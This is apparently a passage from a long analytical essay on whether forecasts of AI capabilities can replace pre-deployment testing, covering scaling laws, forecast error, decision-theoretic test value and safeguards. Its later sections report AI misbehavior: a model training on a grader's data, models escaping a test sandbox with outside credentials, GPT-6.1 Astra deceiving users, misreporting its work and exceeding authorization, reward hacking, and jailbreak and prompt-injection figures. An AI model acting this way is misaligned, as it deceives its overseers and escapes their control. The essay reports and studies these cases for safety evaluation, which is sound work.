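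The developer could learn faster by looking at the size of each error instead of counting forecasts as right or wrong. Twenty forecasts that all came within a point of the measured score would be good evidence that errors of 10 points are rare. But to work out how rare, the developer would have to assume that the next model's error comes from the same distribution as the earlier errors, an assumption it could not check from the record alone.

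### Forecasts come from tests

Even if all four conditions hold, the argument applies only to testing a particular model. Somebody still had to test earlier models to find the scaling trend behind the forecast. Perfect forecasts without any tests would need another basis, such as a theory that derived a model's abilities from its design and training data.

A perfect forecast may need only a few tests, though. Suppose a capability score follows *a* log *s* + *b* exactly, where *s* is the scale of the model. Two exact measurements at different scales would determine *a* and *b*, and a forecaster could then predict every later model's score without another test. More tests would improve the forecast only if measurements were noisy or the trend might change, and in either case nobody could yet be sure that the forecast was exact.

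Tests used to build forecasts also don't have to happen before release. A forecaster can use test results from models that have been public for a year, or from small models that a developer trains as experiments. Small models cost less to train and are less likely to be dangerous. If their results exactly predicted the finished model's capabilities, testing the small models would be enough.

In practice, tests of small or past models may not reveal the most important information, which is where a dangerous capability begins. If the capability appears only below a certain training loss, as the gains on the exam-style benchmarks did, tests of weaker models may show loss falling steadily without revealing that threshold.

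Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how much a forecaster can learn about a new model from past ones. They collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover general skills such as mathematics and coding more than dangerous capabilities. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. One roughly measures the model's general ability, and the other reflects whether it does better in some domains than in others.

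They then predicted the scores of 27 models, each time using only models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. For a typical model, the median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. They concluded that a small test of the new model improves predictions more than data on additional past models does. Part of the improvement is automatic, because their measure counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Still, the large errors with a single score suggest that it is hard to predict a new model's scores from earlier models alone.

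If errors are normally distributed, the median error of 4.83 points corresponds to a σ of about 7.2. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a model predicted to score 10 points below the threshold would then still be worth testing. The median error of 2.57 points corresponds to a σ of about 3.8, which is just small enough to skip the test. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a few of their errors were much larger than the rest, which raises the value of testing. The more accurate forecast also requires ten tests of the new model, so it replaces only some of the testing.

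Forecasts also get worse with age. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, using human reviewers' scores for 2,611 recorded interviews. The agent's reliability changed even between the company's logged updates. They estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability would be as large as the biggest change they had seen from any update, though they warned the figure is imprecise. Scaling trends may stay accurate longer, but a forecaster who relies on old measurements has the same problem whenever developers change how they train models.

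### A formal model of testing over time

The worked example covers one decision about one AI system, whereas Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of developers testing a series of increasingly capable systems. They place every danger on a single scale and write *y*ₜ for the true danger level of the newest system at time *t*. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. In the model, tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate is never too high. The model does not include the harm that a dangerous system would cause.

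Testing can be more thorough at some levels of danger than at others. Bova and colleagues represent this with a sensitivity function *r*(*y*), the rate at which tests detect danger at level *y*. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is then

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *x* to *y*ₜ. If the sensitivity is a constant *k* and the danger threshold is *y*\*, the chance that testers have not yet noticed the crossing is exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). With *k* = 0.5, for example, they would miss a system one level above the threshold about 61% of the time, and one five levels above it about 8% of the time.

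The formula gives two measures of how well testing works. Bias is the average gap between the estimated and true levels of danger. It settles at about 1/*k* when sensitivity is constant. Lag is how long it takes to notice that a system has crossed the threshold.

Bova and colleagues compared two testing programs, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger rose by one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The expected lag was 0.5 steps for the more sensitive program and 1.5 steps for the other, which had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

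They then supposed that nobody had built good tests for the most severe dangers, so that sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above level 6. The stronger program still had only about a 10% chance of missing the crossing, but the weaker program's chance rose to 40%. The weaker program's expected lag fell slightly, to 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out crossings that testers never noticed. When the threshold lay in the poorly tested range, both programs missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

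Testing can therefore fail in two ways. Estimates of danger can suddenly fall far behind the true level once systems become too capable for existing tests to measure. Testers can also be late to notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold, because they prepared for dangers below the threshold but not above it. Bova and colleagues attribute both failures partly to competition, which leaves developers less time and money to build new tests, and partly to uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow.

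The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, since real tests raise false alarms and nobody knows how to derive a sensitivity function from published evaluations. But the model shows how errors in tests become errors in forecasts. If testers underestimate the danger of today's systems and use that estimate to predict tomorrow's, they will build tests for the wrong level and underestimate the danger again. Relying on a past trend can also make them slow to notice that progress has sped up. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests close to the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

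An accurate forecast would change this advice. Bova and colleagues write that testers who could predict the next system's danger level should place all their resources "on and just before that new danger level". This doesn't show that testing remains worthwhile however good forecasts become, because Bova and colleagues only ask how to divide a testing budget. Their model has no measure of harm, so it can't be used to work out when a test is worth running. A developer with an exact forecast could use the predicted level as its estimate, which would have no bias or lag, without running any tests. The advice is more useful when a forecast is good but not certain, because if a system tested at its predicted level of danger falls short of it, testers have evidence that the forecast was wrong.

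## Forecast error: how closely capabilities can be predicted, and what the remaining error implies

No forecasting method is exact, so the case for skipping a test depends on how large the errors are and when they happen. Both depend on what the forecaster knows. A developer that has just trained a model knows how much compute it used and can measure its loss. A regulator planning for next year must first guess how much compute developers will buy and which training methods they will invent.

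### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models that used a thousandth as much compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) repeats a caveat from OpenAI's report that performance on individual problems could worsen as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly. A danger threshold may concern one skill, so a developer can't rely on a smooth average to predict when a model will reach it.

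Forecasts from one company's models have few data points, because developers train only a handful of sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by pooling 77 public models from 21 families. They assumed that a few underlying numbers, *S*, summarize what a model can do. Its score on a harder task is then

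*Y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β* · *S* + *α*))),

an S-shaped curve that all the families share. Within a family, *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but some families get more ability than others from the same compute. Three numbers were enough to explain about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. About four months after publishing the predictions, they checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted scores well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On some of these tasks, the models used to fit the curves had scored only slightly better than chance.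 Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues' method also predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from models that trailed it by more than 10%.

These results are good evidence that some "emergent" abilities were predictable. But Ruan and colleagues predicted the new model's results on hard benchmarks from *S*, which comes from the same model's scores on simpler ones. Their method, like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, therefore replaces only some of the testing.

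For dangerous capabilities, the best score achievable with a given amount of compute matters more than the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this limit from about 7,000 models. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall on or below. They then checked what share of models from the next few months did so. On four of the benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

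That figure counts the models that exceeded the curve but doesn't measure by how much. It also covers only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so it is evidence that the curves stay accurate over time, but little evidence about larger amounts. The curves did not stay accurate on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters scored 3% at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best models of that size went from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on model size would have missed nearly all of the improvement in mathematics.

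The most precise forecasts concern very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a model would learn induction, the ability to detect a repeating sequence and copy what came next the last time. Before a model learns induction, it develops an internal component that reads the previous token, and Howe used the formation of this component as an early warning. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting points, the component formed a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training run. The training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning.

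Howe used half of these models to set a prediction interval about 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within it in all 15 other models. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new models. It was right for 10 of 10 models with a wider design and 9 of 10 that learned a different artificial language.

The rule failed in further experiments. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and induction. The ratio between the two steps was steadier. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came, and a forecast using this ratio was right for all five new models. Howe also designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful even without induction. With this language, the warning appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Howe eliminated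 these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of induction in the model's behavior.

These models had at most two layers, and Howe trained them on a single graphics card. Howe writes that the study does not establish that the method would work on frontier models. A developer trains a frontier model only once and so has no identical runs from which to learn the interval. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of an internal component that forms before the capability appears.

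*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a possible remedy for another difficulty, which is that small models score near zero. Researchers give the models hints of varying strength, fit a single curve relating accuracy to compute and hint level, and use it to predict how larger models will do without hints.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Many attempts to forecast benchmark scores do worse than these. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not yet tried the usual methods on demanding reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Such tasks are closer than the older benchmarks to what today's dangerous-capability tests measure.

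Shifts in probability among the wrong answers make single multiple-choice questions hard to predict, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these shifts do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on each of 100 questions with four options. If it always divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model scores 100%. If it always puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it scores 0%, even though the probability of the correct answer is the same.

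Trends for the wrong options would help a forecaster only if each option on each question had its own trend. The probabilities of the correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

The study, published at the ICML conference in 2025, covered only models with up to 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues did not make forecasts, so their results don't show how large the errors would be. Their explanation also doesn't apply directly to tests in which a model writes its own answers or breaks into a practice network, because such tests have no fixed list of wrong options.

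Some forecasts fail because of the forecaster's methods. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with 268 million. They could not see a scaling trend when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Some of the trends that other researchers have called unreliable may therefore come from poorly tuned small models.

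Even a good trend becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated, because small errors compound. If a forecaster gets the exponent of a power law wrong by 0.005, the prediction will be off by about 0.5% for a model with three times the compute, but by about 3.5% for one with a thousand times the compute. An all-or-nothing score can make a small error like this much larger, as in the ten-digit sums.

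### A model five months ahead of its trend

Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. A model's chance of success depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic calculated its version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

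The eight models that advanced Anthropic's frontier up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lay close to a straight line that rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only about 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. Both figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which puts that model within the error bars of the historical trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the card, also places the model almost exactly on the line.

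The same trend was therefore nearly right about one model and badly wrong about another, and nothing in its record up to February suggested that the errors would differ so much. If a danger threshold had been three points above the predicted level, a developer relying on the forecast would have judged both models to be below it, but Mythos Preview would have been above it.

Some of the 5.8 points may be measurement error. Mythos Preview's score has large error bars because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and Anthropic warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the result. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, has its own version, which gives a different picture of recent progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the two differ because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent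 tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

If the jump was real, its cause determines whether anyone could have predicted it. Mowshowitz attributes it to the model's larger size. If he is right, a forecast based on model size would have been more accurate than one based on release dates, and Anthropic knew the size long before release. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credits advances made by its human researchers. Neither forecast would have captured those advances, although the company could have seen their effects in smaller experiments.

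After a surprise, a forecaster must decide whether the trend has changed. To test this, Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The second line rose by about 28.8 points a year if it began at Opus 4.5, and by 67.4 if it began at Opus 4.6, which left only two data points to fit. Six months ahead, the two forecasts would differ by about 19 points, more than three times the size of the original surprise.

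By November, there was better evidence that the trend had changed. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress with access to internal information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would have predicted about half of the actual progress.

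### When loss itself speeds up

Scaling laws predict loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, better than they predict any other quantity, but even loss can depart from its trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on text it had kept out of their training data. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* estimates from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, and someone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement.

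The scaling laws can hold despite this error, because they predict loss from inputs such as compute and data. To forecast loss at a future date, a forecaster must also predict those inputs and any research that makes better use of them. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The measurements may also mislead. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

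A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can avoid this source of error by measuring the model's loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their designs differ. A developer could therefore look up what an earlier model with that loss could do. But a model with a lower loss than any before it has no earlier model to compare with, and this is the kind of model most likely to be the first with a new dangerous capability.

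*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, links several new abilities to levels of loss. The third column below converts each loss to the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
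| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Fluent conversation and solving open problems in mathematics were separated by only about ten percentage points in predicting the next token. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. OpenAI could predict its next model's loss exactly and still not know what the model would be able to do in cybersecurity or biology. Pachocki expects more capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. He acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them, so tests of the finished model could miss them too.

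### From score to harm

A developer that could predict every benchmark score exactly would still have to work out how much harm the model could do, and scores are a poor unit for that. Unlike equal differences in money or distance, equal differences on a capability index represent equal amounts only within the statistical model that defines the index. In that model, equal steps in capability are equal steps in the logarithm of the odds of success on a task, so moving from a 50% chance of success to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95% is the same gain each time.

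Those gains can have very unequal effects on danger. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, the model's chance of completing it rises from 0.1% to about 4%, then 28%, then 61%, by the same arithmetic as for the ten-digit sums. Without knowing which tasks must succeed for a user to cause serious harm, nobody can tell whether an extra 5.8 points makes a model slightly or much more dangerous.

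Anthropic found this gap when it assessed whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research. On each of three open-ended tasks, the model passed the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work, and on two it passed the 40-hour level. Yet Anthropic concluded from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In one case, the model had finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a better measurement by chance. Only one of 18 staff members surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

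In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam draws on data about OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so a forecast of benchmark scores may overstate how useful a model will be at work.

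Such a forecast doesn't necessarily overstate danger, because a criminal may need only one success, while an employer needs reliable work. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, someone who can make 100 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

A benchmark test of the finished model leaves the same gap. GPT-6 Astra's virology score, for example, doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. But testers who have the model can measure something closer to the harm, for instance by comparing how novices do with and without it. Forecasting that result would require a record of similar trials on earlier models. Few exist because they are slow and expensive, so forecasts are likely to be best for the measurements that are least informative about harm.

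### Later elicitation

A forecast that is accurate when a model is released can be wrong six months later. OpenAI's record shows how much elicitation can add. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from further training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have shown almost no change in capabilities.

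By studying weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted how much stronger models would gain from step-by-step prompting and from reasoning several times and choosing the most common answer. They could do this because both techniques already existed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a forecast made only from models released before October 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving. The researchers chose that date as the hardest case for their method. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of its four capability measures.

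Better software around a model can also change what it can do. In Anthropic's survey, four of the 18 staff members gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of becoming able to replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the programs and tools through which it acts. Anthropic suspects the number would have been lower if it had discussed the question with them. Even so, it could not settle whether three more months of work would be enough by testing Mythos Preview with the scaffolding available in April.

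Improvements in elicitation after release therefore weaken pre-deployment tests as well as forecasts, though forecasts may handle them better. A forecaster can study how much earlier models' scores rose in the months after release and add a similar margin to the new model's result. The margin would be rough, but leaving it out means assuming that elicitation won't improve after release.

### When the test is the worse estimate

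The comparison so far has favored tests by treating their results as the truth. Tests also have errors, sometimes larger than a forecast's would be. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

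A simple trend would have given about as good a forecast. METR had estimated task lengths of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If task length kept growing at that rate, a model released in February 2026 would reach about nine hours. METR's measurement doesn't show whether that forecast was too high or too low.

Changing the test can also make new results hard to compare with old ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of seven AI systems on two versions of METR's test. A tenfold difference between systems on the old version corresponded to about a sixteenfold difference on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this would see progress speed up partly because the test had changed.

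Tests often underestimate capability because testers run out of time or fail to bring out what a model can do. Outside testers who gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem described their results as a lower bound, since the schedule limited how many experiments the model could run. Anthropic also found that a software bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, and repeated its tests of Opus 4.6. Tests can also overestimate capability. On one task, Mythos Preview found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic discarded such attempts, which would otherwise have inflated the score.

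A forecast is most likely to be more accurate than a test result when it slightly extends a steady trend of precise measurements and the new test is small, rushed or too easy. If the result then falls far below the forecast, testers should suspect a fault in the test before concluding that the model is weak. A result far above the forecast is harder to dismiss, as Mythos Preview showed.

A developer can combine a forecast with a test result. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is an average that weights each number by the inverse square of its standard error. Suppose a trend predicts a score of 90 with a standard error of 5, and a noisy test gives 102 with a standard error of 10. The forecast gets four times the weight of the test, and the combined estimate is 92.4, with a standard error of about 4.5. If the danger threshold is 100, the chance that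 the model is above it rises from 2.3% on the forecast alone to about 4.5%. That is just above the 4% cutoff for safeguards at the stakes of the earlier worked example, so the test changes the decision even though it is only half as precise as the forecast.

The calculation is different when a test gives only a lower bound. Suppose testers establish that the same model's true score is at least 95, but don't know how much higher it might be. This rules out the part of the forecast below 95, so the chance that the model is above the threshold rises from 2.3% to about 14%. If they establish only that the score is at least 80, the chance barely changes, because a score below 80 was already very unlikely under the forecast. A strong result can therefore be alarming even when it falls short of the threshold, while a weak one offers little reassurance unless testers also have evidence that they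 elicited the model's capabilities well.

Both calculations assume that the forecast and the test fail for different reasons. In practice, the forecast usually comes from earlier tests, which may have missed the same capabilities as the new test. If testers lacked the same tool every time, the forecast and the new result will both be too low and will seem to confirm each other. To find this kind of error, testers need a new elicitation method, which they can also use on earlier models to correct the trend.

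## Propensities and safeguards: what a capability forecast leaves out

Even if all of these errors disappeared and a developer knew before training exactly what its next model would be able to do, it would still have reason to test the finished model, because the release decision also depends on things that a capability forecast leaves out. These include the model's propensities, or what it tends to do with its abilities, and how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse the model.

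### Two models with the same abilities

Suppose two models, A and B, have identical capabilities, which the developer predicted exactly. Both could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, which puts them above the danger threshold. Model A nearly always refuses requests for this help, even when users disguise them, and it accurately reports what it has done. Model B complies with disguised requests much more often, and it sometimes tells users that it has checked its work when it hasn't.

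The earlier example assumed that safeguards costing 4 would prevent all of a dangerous model's harm of 100. Suppose instead that, if released with safeguards, model A still causes the harm with probability 0.02 and model B with probability 0.5. Including the cost of safeguards, the expected loss is then 6 for A and 54 for B. If holding a model back costs 20 in lost sales and benefits, the developer should release A and hold back B.

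Now suppose the developer has one finished model and thinks it equally likely to be like A or like B. Releasing it with safeguards has an expected loss of 30, so without a test the developer should hold it back and lose 20. With an error-free test of the safeguards, the developer would have a 50% chance of releasing the model and would otherwise hold it back, which lowers the expected loss to 13. The test is worth 7, even though the developer is certain of the model's capabilities and would gain nothing by measuring them.

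Filters on users' requests do not stop model B from making false reports. A company that let model B edit its software would have to check whatever the model reported, or keep the model away from work where a false report could do damage.

For misuse, the difference between A and B matters only because both models are dangerous. If neither could help anyone build a weapon, it wouldn't matter how easily their refusals broke down, and a forecast well below the threshold would be enough to judge the misuse risk. Models in 2023 were closer to that case. OpenAI now treats GPT-6 Astra as above its High threshold in biology, so its decisions about such models depend heavily on safeguards.

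Two Anthropic products partly match the thought experiment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable broadly, with classifiers (programs that screen requests) that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic mostly limits it to organizations it has vetted. A forecast of the model's capabilities would be the same for both products, so Anthropic could not use it to determine which one was safe to offer to everyone.

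In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. This is true only if the classifiers stopped blocking harmless requests and kept blocking dangerous ones, and the only way to find out is to test them on both kinds.

### Behavior does not simply follow capability

A capability forecast might still be enough if behavior followed from ability, so that anyone who knew what a model could do would also know what it tended to do. Recent models don't fit that pattern. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, publishes its results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes these three models from November 2026:

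| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon gets past the safeguards. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives examples such as skipping verification steps and tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

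Small success rates add up when people can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times to get help with a chemical weapon would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Neither model's safeguards would reliably stop a patient attacker, but a developer would want to know which of these two levels of protection its model had.

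These figures don't control for capability, so part of the gap between OpenAI's models and Google's could reflect a difference in ability. But the ranking of companies changes with the behavior that Gray Swan measures. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Ruan's and Zeng's groups found that two or three numbers can summarize most of the differences in models' scores on general benchmarks. If good behavior were just another result of general ability, roughly the same ranking should hold for all of these hazards.

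The gaps can be much wider than those in the table. In July 2026, the security nonprofit FAR.AI searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one for either model above $14,200. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The harm a release adds therefore also depends on which other models are already available, and a forecast of the new model's capabilities leaves that out too.

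Models from a single company give a closer comparison. Anthropic placed several Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model's actions. In most scenarios, a model could complete its task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the same period, the models became better at breaking into software. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding vulnerabilities.

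Other evidence suggests the opposite relationship. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May 2025, describes a benchmark on which more capable models tended to be more misaligned, meaning more inclined to act against their developers' or users' intentions. A forecaster extending that pattern would have expected the Mythos models to escape more often as they improved.

Training helps explain why a model's behavior can improve or worsen. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results, on many tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and its bad behavior spread beyond those tasks. The researchers think their normal training might plausibly produce a similar model without their efforts to prevent cheating. In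 other work, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct faults such as deception, and the agents found methods that made a model safer while preserving its capabilities. These experiments are better evidence of training's effects than the rankings are, because the researchers changed the training themselves instead of comparing models that differ in many ways.

### The model OpenAI held back

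OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards.

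Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the report did not identify them.

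Without those evaluations or the model's rates of misbehavior, outsiders can't judge how bad the model was or how close the decision was. Still, even an exact capability forecast would have missed the misbehavior. It would have shown that the new model was more useful than the old one, which is a reason to release it. The test results reversed the plan, so they had value in the decision-theory sense. OpenAI might have learned the same things later by using the model internally, but that would have been a slower and less systematic test.

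By mid-November, Gray Swan had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found the lowest reward-hacking rate of any model in its tracker. Cheating on tasks is only loosely related to the faults Jain described, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI fixed them. But it suggests that behavior can differ sharply between models released or planned within a few weeks of each other, which leaves a forecaster little time to find a trend.

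### Forecasting behavior as well

If developers could predict capabilities, propensities and the strength of safeguards, the forecast might cover everything. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to predict how models will behave once the public uses them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), addresses failures that are too rare to appear in a safety test but can still happen often in use. A test may use a few thousand queries, while a public model answers billions a day. To detect such failures early, the researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Even a query that seems not to draw out a harmful answer may have a small chance of doing so.

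Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly linearly with log *n* when *n* is large. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk from −4 to −3, or to three quarters of its size. The straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to −2.25 and then about −1.69. One query in 100,000 should therefore draw out the harmful answer at least 2% of the time. A test that asked 1,000 such queries once each would probably have found nothing.

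Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also used multiple-choice questions to predict how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and similar actions under the worst of many thousands of instructions about its role. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. They caution that the model's answers might not match what it does in open-ended situations.

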